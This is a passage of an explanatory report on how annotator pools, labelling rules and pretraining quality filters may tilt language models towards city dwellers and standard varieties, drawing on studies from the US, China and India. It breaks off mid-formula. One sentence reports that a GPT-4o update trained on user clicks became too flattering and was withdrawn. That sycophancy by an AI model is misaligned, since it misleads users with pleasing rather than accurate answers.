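# City, Region and Dialect in Annotator Pools: Whose Preferences a Language Model Learns Within One Language

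## What is metropolitan bias in an annotator pool?

Companies that build AI assistants pay people, called annotators, to judge the assistants' answers, and they train later versions on those judgements. The annotators whose judgements go into one dataset are its annotator pool. A pool has a metropolitan bias if people from a language's main cities make up a larger share of the pool than of all the language's speakers. Text can also be biased towards these cities, and so can norms, such as the rules annotators use to decide what a good answer looks like.

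Suppose someone in Egypt types in Arabic that their refrigerator has died and it is forty degrees outside, and asks what to do. An answer that suits a flat in Cairo is to book a repair for this afternoon through an app, buy ice from the shop downstairs and order dinner in. In a village in Upper Egypt, it would suit the person better to ask a neighbour for space in their refrigerator, cook the meat tonight, and ring the repairman in the market town to find out which day he comes by. Both answers use the same plain Arabic, and neither contains a mistake.

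Suppose that everyone who compares the two answers lives in Cairo. Most of them sensibly pick the app answer, because it is what they would do themselves. The dataset records only that the app answer beat the neighbour answer, not where the raters live. Training then pushes the assistant towards apps and ice, and a villager who asks the same question gets advice suited to a flat in Cairo. This can happen without anyone disliking villagers or even thinking about them.

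### How an assistant is made

The first stage is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a large body of text. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under the European Union's AI Act, puts the text at more than ten trillion tokens. The sources include Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), pages from OpenAI's own crawler, partners' archives, text from other models and material commissioned from vendors. Filters then remove duplicates and low-quality pages.

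After pretraining, a model has learned a great deal but does not behave like an assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) shows how Meta's Llama 3.1 at this stage completed the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It gave George W. Bush, then continued with the governor of Florida, and then John McCain and an unrelated encyclopedia entry about the calendar for 2009.

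Turning such a model into an assistant takes human examples and human judgements. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set out the recipe that made this standard practice. The team at OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and trained the model to imitate them, a step called fine-tuning. The contractors then ranked several of the model's own answers to each of some 33,000 prompts. The team used these rankings, the preference data, to train a reward model, a separate model trained only to predict which answer the contractors would prefer.

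The contractors had no part in the last step. The assistant produced answers to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored each answer, and the training procedure adjusted the assistant towards answers that scored well. The rankings of a few dozen people therefore shaped answers that none of them saw. To save money, the team had only one contractor label most comparisons, so the recorded "human preference" for most pairs of answers was one person's.

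Lambert now counts preference training as one of three methods that follow pretraining, along with fine-tuning on examples and reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result, such as a sum or a piece of code. Developers often skip preference training for checkable tasks, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026), but no program can check the refrigerator answer. Lambert describes preference training as largely a matter of style and of preferences that are hard to quantify, and one would expect people in a Cairo flat and a village house to differ on these.

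Developers have also stopped using human raters for some preference data. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), the Allen Institute for AI's open model OLMo 3 learned from 125,000 pairs of answers that a simple heuristic had sorted into better and worse, and from another 125,000 that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had judged. Human taste still enters the process through the text and the people that shaped the judge, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that the new model may inherit the judge's biases. Other developers still pay people to compare answers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, for example, lists "preference selection" among the tasks of its crowd workers.

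### Standard variety and dialect

Linguists call any form of a language a variety. *The Sociolinguistic Foundations of Language Modeling* (2024) sorts varieties by who is speaking, in what setting and in what period, and uses the word *dialect* for differences that come from the speakers' background. A dialect is a variety that belongs to a region or social group and has its own grammar, vocabulary or sounds. The word carries no judgement of worth. The standard variety is the one that schools, government and national media use. For "Do you understand me?", a German schoolbook would have *Verstehst du mich?*, while a dialect speaker might ask *Versteasch du mi?*, which is also the title of a 2026 paper on language models and non-standard language.

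The line between a dialect and a separate language is partly a matter of convention. Some people count Scots as a dialect of English, and others count it as a language. *Variation is the Norm* (2026) treats dialects and languages as cultural constructs and asks researchers to state the criteria they used to draw the line. The choice affects any count of an annotator pool, because an English pool without Scots speakers has a gap there only if Scots counts as English.

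*Standard Language Ideology in AI-Generated Language* (2024) argues that no real community speaks the standard variety, which is an abstraction that draws its prestige from people in power. In the United States, on this account, the standard reflects norms associated with middle-class white men, and people define it by contrast with varieties such as African American English. This view fits Arabic very well, since Arabs learn the standard variety at school and speak something else at home. It fits less well where educated speakers come close to the standard in ordinary conversation. But even there the standard is tied to class and schooling at least as much as to place, so it is not simply the way people talk in the capital.

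The standard also has a practical advantage with language models. *Versteasch du mi?* traces this advantage to universal schooling and mass literacy, which together produced the large amount of uniform text a model needs to learn what usually comes next.

### Four kinds of skew

"Metropolitan bias" can refer to where annotators live, which dialect they speak, where the text comes from, or who writes the labelling rules. People often confuse these because in many countries the same few cities hold the universities, publishers and technology companies, but each kind of bias can occur without the others.

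An annotator can live in a major city and still speak a nonstandard dialect. Berlin has its own dialect, in which *ich* ("I") becomes *ick* and *das* ("that") becomes *dit*, and Germans have long associated it with the working class. A pool full of Berliners who talk like this would heavily overrepresent the capital without favouring standard German. BehanBox's *India’s AI Boom Runs On Women’s Unpaid Care And Cognitive Labour* (2026) describes a case from AI work in Mumbai. Muskan, a former schoolteacher in Govandi, a suburb of dense settlements and waste-processing sites, records scripts about pregnancy and family planning for a women's health chatbot. The chatbot's users are women from her own slum, and it depends on her voice and accent to reach them. A survey that recorded only "Mumbai" would not distinguish Muskan from a banker in another part of the city.

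The line between city and country is also blurred. Mehrotra, in *Human Touch*, quotes Jai Natarajan, a vice president of the labelling company iMerit, on the children of villagers who moved to India's smaller cities: "They are essentially urban, but not quite." A villager who moves to the capital may also keep the village dialect for life.

Annotators can live even farther from where their rules are set. Indu Nadarajan travels a rural road in Tamil Nadu to a small-town office, where she labels road markings, headlights and animals for self-driving cars. According to the Taipei Times (2026) profile, her employer, NextWealth, is headquartered in the city of Bengaluru and has clients in the United States, Europe and elsewhere in Asia. BehanBox describes a similar arrangement, with the worker in the town of Chittoor, the employer in Hyderabad and the client in London. Sunita Kumari, who leads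 a team at iMerit's office in Ranchi, told Mehrotra that nobody had explained what the work was for, and that she had stopped thinking about it.

These workers mostly label pictures and video, so a villager's taste has little effect on the labels. But The Week's *The Indian women trawling the worst of the internet to train AI* describes women in smaller towns and rural areas who also mark a model's language as "helpful" or "natural-sounding", and for them it matters a great deal who decides what those words mean. Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020), in *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, drew on several weeks of fieldwork at two annotation companies to argue that clients and managers impose categories on annotators. In the instruction documents in Schwartz Reisman Institute's *The data-production dispositif*, workers are reminded that they can lose their jobs if they depart from the instructions.

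At the large developers, staff at headquarters write the rules for annotators. Ouyang and colleagues wrote the labelling instructions themselves and settled hard cases in a shared chat room, and they acknowledged that the model was therefore learning their preferences as well as the contractors'. OpenAI's staff draft and approve the Model Spec, its public statement of how its models should behave, with some outside feedback, according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). RTInsights' *OpenAI's New Guidelines for Reinforcement Learning and Fine-tuning* reports that the company intended the first version, from 2024, partly as guidelines for data labelers. An annotator in Upper Egypt might be instructed to prefer the answer that gets a professional to the door fastest. Even if she would ask a neighbour for shelf space herself, she would mark the app answer as better, and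 her label would record head office's preference instead of her own.

The pretraining text also limits what any pool can do, because annotators choose between answers that a model has already produced. *What Broke & Why* says that reinforcement learning in general reshapes the attempts a model already makes and "cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes." If the text came so overwhelmingly from city life that the neighbour answer never appeared, even a pool made up entirely of villagers could only choose between answers about apps. The prompts matter too. Ouyang and colleagues took most of theirs from customers admitted from a waitlist that began with OpenAI employees, so the questions leaned towards the company's own circle before anyone had rated an answer.

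One presumption behind reward models, according to *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023), is that a model contains only the preferences in the data collected to train it. That is doubtful, because developers usually build a reward model on top of a pretrained language model, which carries over any bias in its own training text. *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes* (2026) likewise argues that standard-language norms enter during data selection, filtering, quality control and alignment.

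Published descriptions of training seldom give enough detail to distinguish city, region and dialect. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra describes the training text as multilingual with strong English coverage and does not mention dialects. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026), a study of how models respond to factual errors, gives more detail than most about its annotators. They came from the United States for English, Germany for German, Nigeria for Yoruba, India for Hindi and China for Chinese, and the paper acknowledges that they do not represent every variety of those languages. But "India" does not show whether the Hindi annotators live in Delhi or in a village in Bihar, or what they speak at home.

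### The claim as a chain

The worry about metropolitan pools consists of five claims, each of which depends on the ones before it. The following sections test them in order.

1. The pool is skewed: city people hold more of it than their share of the language's speakers. Labelling companies that recruit in villages and small towns could make this false, at least for some languages and some tasks.
2. The groups judge differently. Perhaps they don't. Plenty of people in Cairo grew up in villages or have family there, and might like the neighbour answer best. Strict rules could also produce identical labels from everybody, in which case any skew lies with the rule-writers.
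3. Training carries the difference over into the model. A small difference between groups may vanish among thousands of other comparisons, or a model judge may have replaced the annotators altogether. Training could also enlarge the difference, if it turns a modest majority into a fixed habit.
4. The model's behaviour shows it. If the user mentions the village, a capable assistant can adapt, so the effect should be largest when the prompt is silent and the model falls back on a default user, the kind of person its answer fits when nobody has said who is asking.
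5. People are worse off. A villager may shrug at the app answer, ask again and lose ten seconds. Some dialect speakers may prefer to get their answers in the standard variety. On a question about medicine or a legal deadline, a poor fit could cost a good deal more.

Someone who thinks each of the five claims is 80% likely to be true, given that the earlier ones are, should put the chance that all five are true at only about 33% (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Strong evidence for one claim doesn't make up for weak evidence for a later one.

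The later links can also hold without the earlier ones. An assistant may answer the refrigerator question like a Cairo resident because of its annotators, but the cause could equally be the web pages in its pretraining text, the prompts, or a sentence in the labelling rules. The answer alone is not enough to identify the cause. The cleanest test would be to train a second assistant with the same text, prompts and rules, but with annotators from the villages instead of Cairo, and ask both assistants the same question.

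## Where do the people who label training data live?

Census offices in most countries publish the approximate share of people who live in the main cities. The same figure is hard to find for an annotator pool, because the companies that run the pools rarely report where annotators live in more detail than the country.

### Crowd workers in the United States

The closest thing to a direct count is a survey of 421 American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people sign up to do small paid tasks, such as labelling a picture. In *The Challenges of Crowd Workers in Rural and Urban America*, Flores-Saviaga, Li and colleagues (2020) sorted the workers by ZIP code and placed 290 (69%) in urban areas, 114 (27%) in rural areas and 17 (4%) in "super rural" ones. "Super rural" is a term from federal ambulance rules for the most thinly populated quarter of non-urban ZIP codes.

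The 69% is not a reliable estimate of how many Mechanical Turk workers live in urban areas, because the researchers sought out rural workers to compare with urban ones. They emailed rural workers they already knew and recruited others through them, which is a sensible way to compare the groups but makes the sample more rural. The US Census Bureau counts about 80% of Americans as urban. Under the census definition the researchers cite, a town of 2,500 people can qualify as urban, so a worker in a small Kansas farm town may fall into the same group as one in Manhattan.

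Urban workers had typically joined Mechanical Turk in 2015, and rural workers in 2018. Many urban workers also had jobs as managers or accountants, while rural workers groomed pets, mowed lawns or painted houses. Yet the two groups scored similarly on individualism and attitudes to time. The researchers reported no significant difference, although the p-value for attitudes to time was 0.02, which most researchers would call significant. They suggest that Mechanical Turk may attract people with a similar outlook wherever they live. If so, recruiting more rural workers adds less rural opinion than one would hope. However, neither scale has much to do with judging an assistant's answers.

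An older study gives a better idea of the true share. Huff and Tingley (2015), cited in *Characterizing the Global Crowd Workforce* (Posch, Bleier and colleagues, 2018), compared American Mechanical Turk workers with respondents to a large national election survey and found that the two groups were similarly spread between rural and urban areas. This suggests that the platform's American workers had little rural or urban skew a decade ago, provided the election survey itself reached rural people in the right numbers.

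Posch and colleagues also ran their own survey on CrowdFlower, then the main rival platform, and collected 11,946 usable responses from ten countries in 2016 and 2017. They asked about gender, age, marital status, household size, education, employment and income, but not whether people lived in a city or a village. The survey was entirely in English, which must have excluded many people with less schooling in Indonesia or Brazil.

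### Labelling bases in inland China

Chinese companies often recruit annotators far from their headquarters, which makes the regional skew in their annotator pools harder to predict. *Global data empires* (Wu, Muldoon and Xia, 2025) reports that the big firms of Beijing, Hangzhou and Shenzhen send much of their labelling to "data labelling bases" in poorer inland provinces such as Guizhou, Gansu and Shanxi. Wages there are low, local governments waive the rent, and strict rules on exporting data make it hard to send the work abroad. For the study, researchers visited eleven sites between 2019 and 2024 and interviewed 192 people, 102 of them annotators and their supervisors.

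One of these bases opened in 2018 in a Guizhou community that the state had built to resettle poor families. At the local government's request, it gave priority to women with little schooling, middle-aged women and divorcees. An AI company is unlikely to find a pool that differs much more from a metropolitan one.

Such programmes employ few people, however. By the end of 2023, one run by technology companies, charities and local governments had opened 17 county centres and employed about 5,800 people in all, nearly 70% of them women, according to Initium Media's *教會機器認識蘋果之後，縣城「寶媽」被 AI 拋棄* (2026; roughly, "After teaching machines to recognise apples, county-town mothers are abandoned by AI"). The work moved away from these centres as the models improved.

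Inland labelling sites are not always rural. Friday Harbor (2026), a site hosted by the University of Washington, describes the industry as spread across provincial capitals, second-tier cities, county business parks and university towns. Five of the eleven sites that Wu and colleagues visited were in Shanghai, Hangzhou or Chongqing. They chose sites where they could get access, so the proportion is not an estimate of how much labelling happens in big cities, but it shows that labelling continues there alongside the county bases.

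It can be unclear where even a single annotator lives. Yan and Ma (2024), in *Remote county taps into AI buzz*, profile Zhang Juan, who labels data in Jishishan, a remote county. She rents a room in the county seat and sends about 2,000 yuan a month to her family in their home village. A survey could place her in a town or a village, depending on whether it asked for her address or where she came from.

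### Villages and small towns in India

The American firm Scry AI estimates that at least 200,000 annotators, roughly half of the world's total, work in India's villages and small towns. The estimate appears in a report from the news agency AFP, in the version published by the Ugandan newspaper New Vision. The Star's version, *Rural India powers global AI models* (2026), describes Chandmani Kerketta, 27, who tends crops by day and labels data at night from her home in the eastern state of Jharkhand.

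That would make the world's total about 400,000. Posch and colleagues cite an estimate that around nine million people did small online tasks in 2016. Both figures can be right only if Scry AI defines annotators much more narrowly, so the claim of "half" is weak evidence.

Mehrotra reports that NASSCOM, the trade association of India's technology industry, found that more than 80% of data annotation employees come from "rural, semi-rural and underserved backgrounds". This figure describes the employees' backgrounds rather than where they live now, and "underserved" could well include a woman from a Mumbai slum.

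The labelling company NextWealth says it has 5,000 staff in eleven small-town offices and gets about 70% of its work from the United States, according to the BBC's *Why AI is being trained in rural India*. Its co-founder, Mythily Ramesh, describes the small-town recruits as first-generation graduates whose parents are farmers, weavers, tailors and policemen. So these annotators live outside the big cities, but they have spent more years in education than most of their neighbours.

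Karya, a nonprofit based in Bengaluru, recruits further into the countryside. It grew out of a Microsoft research project, and Microsoft's *Project Karya* describes a smartphone platform for language tasks, aimed at people on low incomes, particularly in rural India. Time found it operating in the neighbouring villages of Alahalli and Chilukavadi and selling data to buyers that included large technology companies. By July 2026, according to its own figures, Karya had signed up more than 200,000 workers and paid them $4.42 million. That averages at most about $22 each, so most of them have probably done very little work, and counting registered workers would greatly exaggerate their share of the labels.

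Many annotators in India still work in big cities, including thousands in Noida and Gurugram, on the edge of Delhi, according to ThePrint's *AI is creating lakhs of low-paying jobs in Gurugram, Noida*. One firm there, Macgence, has just over 20 annotators in its Noida office and thousands more who work remotely, so its office address is almost no guide to where its annotators live. Prasanto Roy, a technology policy adviser, told ThePrint that the work is increasingly moving to smaller cities. BehanBox cites a 2025 report by the recruitment firm Randstad in which job openings grew by nearly 42% in cities like Nagpur and Indore and by 19% in the largest metros. Those figures cover all kinds of jobs, however, and Nagpur and Indore are themselves big cities, with more than two million people each.

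### How much the annotator decides

Much of this rural labelling, like the labelling of road markings in Tamil Nadu, leaves annotators little room for their own judgement, so it has less influence on the preferences a model learns. Mohan Kumar, who labels data in the small town of TN Palayam, told the BBC that small towns and metros serve the same clients and that "the training and skills required are the same".

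Chinese law makes the job even more uniform. According to Wu and colleagues, companies offering generative AI have had to give annotators clear, specific guidelines, train them, and make sure the labelled data is accurate and traceable since August 2023. The companies must also check their models' inputs and outputs for political sensitivity. One company reported 97% to 98% accuracy at its own bases, which it could calculate only if it had already decided which answers were right. According to the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre, Chinese platforms often pay workers only after confirming that the work meets preset standards.

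Speech work is different because it draws on annotators' knowledge of dialect. Desicrew, an outsourcing company with offices in rural Tamil Nadu, does a lot of transcription, and its chief executive told the BBC that machines have to learn how people's speech varies. Someone who grew up with a dialect can correctly transcribe words that an outsider would mishear, even if the job leaves no room for personal judgement. Rural annotators may therefore help a model a good deal in understanding village speech while having almost no influence on its replies.

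Work that leaves more room for taste seems to go to urban graduates. At a labelling factory in Chongqing, one of China's largest cities, Wu and colleagues found more than 500 annotators, mostly recent graduates, working on four floors of a skyscraper that the local government had given the company. Labelling for language models was so experimental that whole batches often had to be redone, and the factory persuaded a client to pay monthly salaries instead of a rate per item. For jobs such as writing dialogue for animated characters, a manager said the factory would prefer people with degrees in language or literature. This is only one factory, but it shows how a company could employ many rural annotators and still leave judgements about language to urban graduates.

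### What the developers have disclosed

Little has been published about where the people who label data for AI assistants live. Ouyang and colleagues, whose contractors ranked answers for OpenAI's InstructGPT in 2022, published the results of a voluntary survey completed by 19 of them. About 22% were Filipino, another 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and nearly 90% had a university degree. The survey recorded nationality, which doesn't establish even the country of residence, since a Filipino contractor might have been working from Dubai.

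Anthropic stated in 2023 that its human feedback came mainly from North Americans who roughly matched the US census. This would rule out a metropolitan bias only if the match covered urban and rural residence, because a pool can match the census on sex, age and ethnicity and still come entirely from cities.

Academic and volunteer projects have been more open. PRISM, a dataset of people's views on AI and their ratings of its answers, drew on 1,500 English-speaking crowd workers in 75 countries and included census-representative samples from the United Kingdom and the United States. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) used it in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* to study what people ask of an assistant in their own words, and they note that it is more diverse than most alignment studies. But 1,500 people across 75 countries is an average of only 20 per country, and the two national samples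 leave fewer than that for each of the others on average. In many of those countries, people who speak English well enough to do online work in it are also more likely than average to live in a city.

Aya, a multilingual dataset released in 2024 by Cohere's research arm and a large group of volunteers, covers far more languages but had a median of only 15 annotators per language. Suppose one in ten speakers of a language lives in a remote region. Even a random sample of 15 speakers would have about a 21% chance of including nobody from that region (0.9¹⁵ ≈ 0.21). The real chance is probably higher because volunteers on an online project are not a random sample.

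None of the four disclosures includes the share of annotators who live in cities.

### Experts and users

Since those disclosures, developers have turned to two other groups for judgements, one of which is professionals. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) describes start-ups that pay white-collar workers to teach their jobs to AI models. In China, Alibaba's platform Siriser and ByteDance's Xpert pay teachers, engineers, architects and writers 100 to 500 yuan per task, according to Novaknown's *China’s Professionals Are Moonlighting for Their Replacements* (2026). A task might be drafting legal advice or working out whether a company is profitable. In June 2026 China's National Data Administration called for industry experts to take a larger part in annotation. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, had already noted that another Chinese labelling policy envisages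 a highly educated workforce.

China Daily (2025) interviewed Cui Xian, a 23-year-old finance graduate in the metropolis of Shenzhen. He asks a model hard questions, evaluates its answers and guides it towards better ones. His work affects how a model answers far more than the work of someone who labels drones by drawing boxes around them.

None of these reports covers where the experts live as a group. Lawyers, architects and financial analysts cluster in cities nearly everywhere, so a pool of them is probably disproportionately urban, though remote work would let a lawyer in a county town join too. Location may not matter for many of their tasks, since whether a company is profitable doesn't depend on where the person reading its accounts lives. It could matter in medicine, where a doctor at a Beijing teaching hospital may mark "see a specialist this week" as the obviously better answer,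 while a doctor in a mountain county would want to know what the patient should do if the road is closed until later.

The other group is the people who use the product. OpenAI disclosed in May 2025 that it had trained an update to GPT-4o partly on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It withdrew the update within days because the model had become too flattering. Anyone with the app can click, wherever they live, so this pool could be much broader than any set of contractors. But frequent users have many more chances to click than occasional ones. Anthropic's figures from September 2025 put use of its assistant Claude in Washington, D.C., at nearly four times what the district's working-age population would predict. Utah was a close second, however, and statewide figures don't separate Salt Lake City from rural areas. The figures also measure use rather than feedback, and the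 people who use an assistant may not be the ones who rate its answers.

### Which way the pools lean

We can't assume that most annotators, by headcount, are city people. Chinese companies and officials deliberately placed labelling work in poor counties, several Indian firms have a policy of recruiting in small towns, and the one proper comparison from the United States found no obvious skew. If "annotator" means anyone who labels anything, some pools may well over-represent small towns.

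The narrower group whose preferences shape an assistant's answers probably leans towards city dwellers. The evidence is indirect: the graduates in the Chongqing skyscraper, the finance graduate in Shenzhen, and the fact that professionals tend to live in cities. A large developer that bought its comparisons from small-town offices could be an exception. Nobody has published figures showing how large the lean is for any major assistant, or whether it differs between languages such as Hindi and German.

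Annotators' education is easier to predict than where they live. Nearly 90% of the InstructGPT contractors who answered the survey had degrees. In the Mechanical Turk survey, 68% of urban workers and 63% of rural workers had degrees, at a time when little more than a third of American adults did. NextWealth's small-town staff are largely graduates as well. The resettled women in Guizhou are the clearest exception, and the county work is becoming scarce. A pool of well-educated villagers could favour the standard variety just as strongly as a pool from the capital.

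## Whose writing does the model learn from before labelling begins?

A model's training text could over-represent city writers even if every annotator lived in a village. City people may publish more of what is online, and developers' web filters may remove more of what rural people wrote.

### Who publishes online

Many training sets begin with Common Crawl, which has scanned the public web regularly since 2008. Its archive holds 194.9 billion page captures, 58% of them with at least 500 characters of usable text, according to *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026). A crawler can fetch only what somebody has put on a public page, so it will miss a villager's advice on keeping meat cold without a refrigerator if she gives it only in conversation or in a voice message.

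Some countries supply more web text per person than others. Western Europe has 5.7% of the world's people but supplies 14.6% of the web corpus in *Global Syntactic Variation in Seven Languages* (2021). The study located pages by national endings such as .nz and left out .com pages, so it probably missed much of the American web. *Mapping Languages* (2020) reports a correlation of only 0.43 between how much web text a country supplies and its population, and warns that poorer and less connected areas are likely to be under-represented.

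Evidence from within a single country is thinner. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) cite research showing that Wikipedia's editors are less likely to come from rural areas and that its coverage of those areas is more limited. They also analysed OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data made up of web pages linked in popular Reddit posts. Of its 311,000 web domains, 1% supply 75% of the documents. The largest sources are the BBC, the Guardian, the Washington Post and the New York Times, which all have their headquarters in London, Washington or New York, although they also report on rural areas.

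### How a quality filter works

Much of a crawl is pornography, stray code or the same privacy policy over and over, so developers have to throw something out. For GPT-3, in 2020, OpenAI used a classifier to pick out "high quality" pages. Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt it from the published description. It works in five steps:

1. The developers choose a reference set of text they assume to be good. For GPT-3 this was Wikipedia, books and the pages linked from Reddit. The rebuilt version used 80 million words of each.
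2. They take a random sample of ordinary web pages for comparison, in this case 240 million words from Common Crawl.
3. They train a classifier to tell the two apart. It learns a weight for each word or short phrase, positive if the phrase points towards the reference set and negative if it points towards the ordinary web.
4. For each new page, the classifier adds up the weights to get a total, z, and converts it into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). A total of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and a total of −1.5 gives about 0.18.
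5. The developers keep the high scorers. Some drop every page below a cutoff. OpenAI instead sampled pages according to their scores.

The rebuilt classifier sorted 91.7% of unseen text correctly. Its score measures only how closely a page resembles the reference set, not whether the page is true or useful. News outlets that fact-checkers rate as unreliable scored about as well as reliable ones.

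Gururangan and colleagues then examined what raised or lowered the score in 10,000 opinion pieces from American school newspapers. On a 100-point scale, pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than pieces about food. Doubling the length of a piece added 9 points, and using words like "I" or "you" took off 5. A short first-person post about food would therefore probably score badly even if its author lived in Manhattan and wrote standard English.

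### The school newspaper test

Web pages seldom show who wrote them or where, so it is hard to check a filter for geographic bias, but a school newspaper has a known location. Gururangan and colleagues collected 910,000 articles that 1,410 American high schools published between 2010 and 2019, scored each one with the rebuilt GPT-3 filter, and matched the schools to census data. They had enough information on 968 schools to estimate how much each characteristic mattered with the others held equal.

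| Difference between two schools | Change in average score, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| County entirely rural instead of entirely urban | −6.9 |
| All adults in the ZIP code have a degree, instead of none | +5.9 |
| Home values twice as high | +1.0 |
| Twice as many students | +0.6 |
| Public school instead of private | +1.5 |

The filter did favour urban schools, and wealth and education don't fully account for the gap. But the effect is modest, since few real pairs of schools differ as much as those compared in the first two rows, and all the characteristics together explain only 14% of the variation in scores. An article's topic can affect its score far more than its school's location does.

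Topic may explain part of the rural gap, because the comparison between schools did not adjust for it. If rural papers run more articles about the homecoming dance and fewer about the election, they will score lower even if their prose is just as polished. The model trains on less rural writing either way, but the remedy would be different.

The sample also includes only schools that used the same website template, which excludes schools with no online newspaper, and the rural figure describes the county, not the student. Even so, the study is a rare direct comparison of urban and rural writing. Later audits have mostly measured country, occupation or dialect instead.

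### Whose websites get through

In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) gathered 10.3 million websites with an "about" page, where people and organisations describe themselves. They extracted the topic, the country and, for individuals, the occupation from these pages, then tested ten filters on another page from each site. Five filters measured a page's quality by comparing it with a reference set, one applied simple rules about length and repetition, and four checked whether the page was in English.

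One of their tests removed the lowest-scoring 10% of pages. A filter that treated every occupation alike would have removed about 10% of each group's pages, but the GPT-3 filter removed 33% of the pages from home inspectors' sites. When the researchers instead kept only the highest-scoring 10% of pages, they kept 38% of those from news correspondents. Pages from people in less prestigious occupations did slightly worse on all five reference-based filters.

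For these filters, a page's topic generally mattered more than the part of the world it came from. The geographic differences were clearest in the language checks. One of them, CLD2, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. Some of the Asian pages mixed English with another language, and in others the check misclassified names of products and places as foreign text. This could affect pages from India, where many people, including those in big cities, mix English and Hindi in a single sentence.

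Lucy and colleagues found no significant link between a country's GDP and its pages' scores. They had expected organisations to score higher than individuals, since organisations can afford editors, but the filters favoured individuals. Neither finding fits the idea that filters simply favour the rich and well connected. The study recorded each site's country but not its town, so it can't show whether the filters favour some cities over others.

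### Newer filters, different tastes

Developers have since changed what they count as good text. According to *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026), a popular filter called DCLM uses artificial instruction-and-answer data and top-rated answers from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms as its reference set. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) examined the pages such a classifier scored lowest and suggests that it may have learned to treat the format of a news article as a sign of low quality. If so, it penalises news, which GPT-3's filter favoured, and we cannot use the school newspaper results to infer which places a DCLM-style filter favours.

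The Allen Institute's technical report *Olmo 3* (2025) describes one of these newer pipelines in detail. The team started with 252.6 billion web documents. Rules about length, symbols, repetition and language removed 84.6% of them, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. A classifier then scored the remaining documents against a reference set similar to DCLM's, to which the team had added two collections of chatbot conversations.

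The team sorted the pages into 24 topics and ranked them by score within each topic. A page about food therefore competes only with other pages about food, which should reduce the kind of topic effect that Gururangan and colleagues found. But topic still affected the next step, when the team chose how much of each topic to include. They trained small models on different mixtures and tested them, and the mixture that performed best greatly increased the share of science, mathematics and software.

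High-scoring pages can also appear in the training data more than once. In an example from *Olmo 3*, the bottom 40% of pages are removed and the top 5% appear seven times each. Even a small bias in the scores could therefore decide whether a page near the 40% cutoff is included. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes following the same approach with twenty quality tiers.

Using chatbot conversations to define good text could also create a feedback loop. If today's assistants write for a city reader, a classifier trained on their answers may favour web pages written for the same reader, and the next model will learn from those pages. Nobody seems to have measured whether this happens.

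The evidence for dialect is better. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, tested 16 filters on web pages and found that 13 were more likely to remove African American English than the English associated with white Americans. They also compared two widely used collections, FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu. FineWeb-Edu is the part of FineWeb that a classifier trained on ratings by Meta's Llama 3 rates as educational. It keeps 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens, according to *GneissWeb* (2025). African American English made up about 0.03% of documents in FineWeb and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, a fall of roughly 97%.

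These percentages are rough, because a classifier decided which documents counted as African American English. When native speakers checked a sample from another collection, they found features of the dialect in fewer than half of the texts, and in only 23% of the texts the classifier was surest about. Many of the others were lists of search terms and rappers' names. African American English has both urban and rural speakers, so the audit is weak evidence of where the lost writing came from.

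Deas and colleagues suggest that the choice of sources may contribute more to the shortage than the choice of filter. Most of the 16 filters scored transcripts of natural conversation higher than tweets or song lyrics, but such transcripts are scarce online. Dialect text that survives filtering is still not on an equal footing with standard text, because models split it into tokens and learn from it differently, as Yang (2026) reports in *The Dialect Tax*.

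*What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) found that most toxic text survived the quality filters it tested. This weakens the argument that quality filters make a model safer by removing abuse, and that this justifies any greater loss of some groups' pages.

### Filters outside English

Filters designed for one kind of text can wrongly remove another. *Jais 3* (2026), which describes a model built mainly for Arabic, reports that when the developers read samples of what a uniform filter had removed, they found that nearly all of it was valid. The valid text included classical passages, dictionaries and Arabic written in Latin letters, which many people use to type their dialect in messages.

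Their own Arabic filter has 23 rules, one of which counts how many words in a text appear on a list of 55 common function words, such as "in" and "from". An early version rejected 56% of a collection of hadith, the sayings attributed to the Prophet Muhammad, because the texts had vowel marks and the words on the list didn't. Few kinds of Arabic have more prestige, so a bad filter doesn't always favour prestigious language. But if the list contains only standard forms, the filter could also fail to recognise function words in dialect. An Egyptian typically writes *mish* for "not", where the standard uses words such as *laysa*.

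Developers also apply English standards of quality to other languages. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) adapted the DCLM and FineWeb-Edu classifiers to choose text in 20 other languages, and models trained on that text performed about as well as those trained with the strongest alternative. But we can't tell from benchmark scores whether the method drops more Bavarian than standard German, or more pages from small towns than from Berlin.

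### A test on 974 local populations

Another approach is to test the trained models instead of the filters. In *Pre-Trained Language Models Represent Some Geographic Populations Better Than Others*, Dunn, Adams and Tayyar Madabushi (2024) collected English-language tweets from within 25 kilometres of 974 airports (the paper also gives the number as 927). Each sample contained one tweet for each of the same 250 common words, such as "family" and "business", to limit the effect of differences in subject matter. They measured how well two families of models, OPT and BLOOM, predicted the tweets.

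The measure is called perplexity. As a model works through a text, it gives a probability to each possible next token. If p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N are the probabilities it gave to the N tokens that actually came next, then

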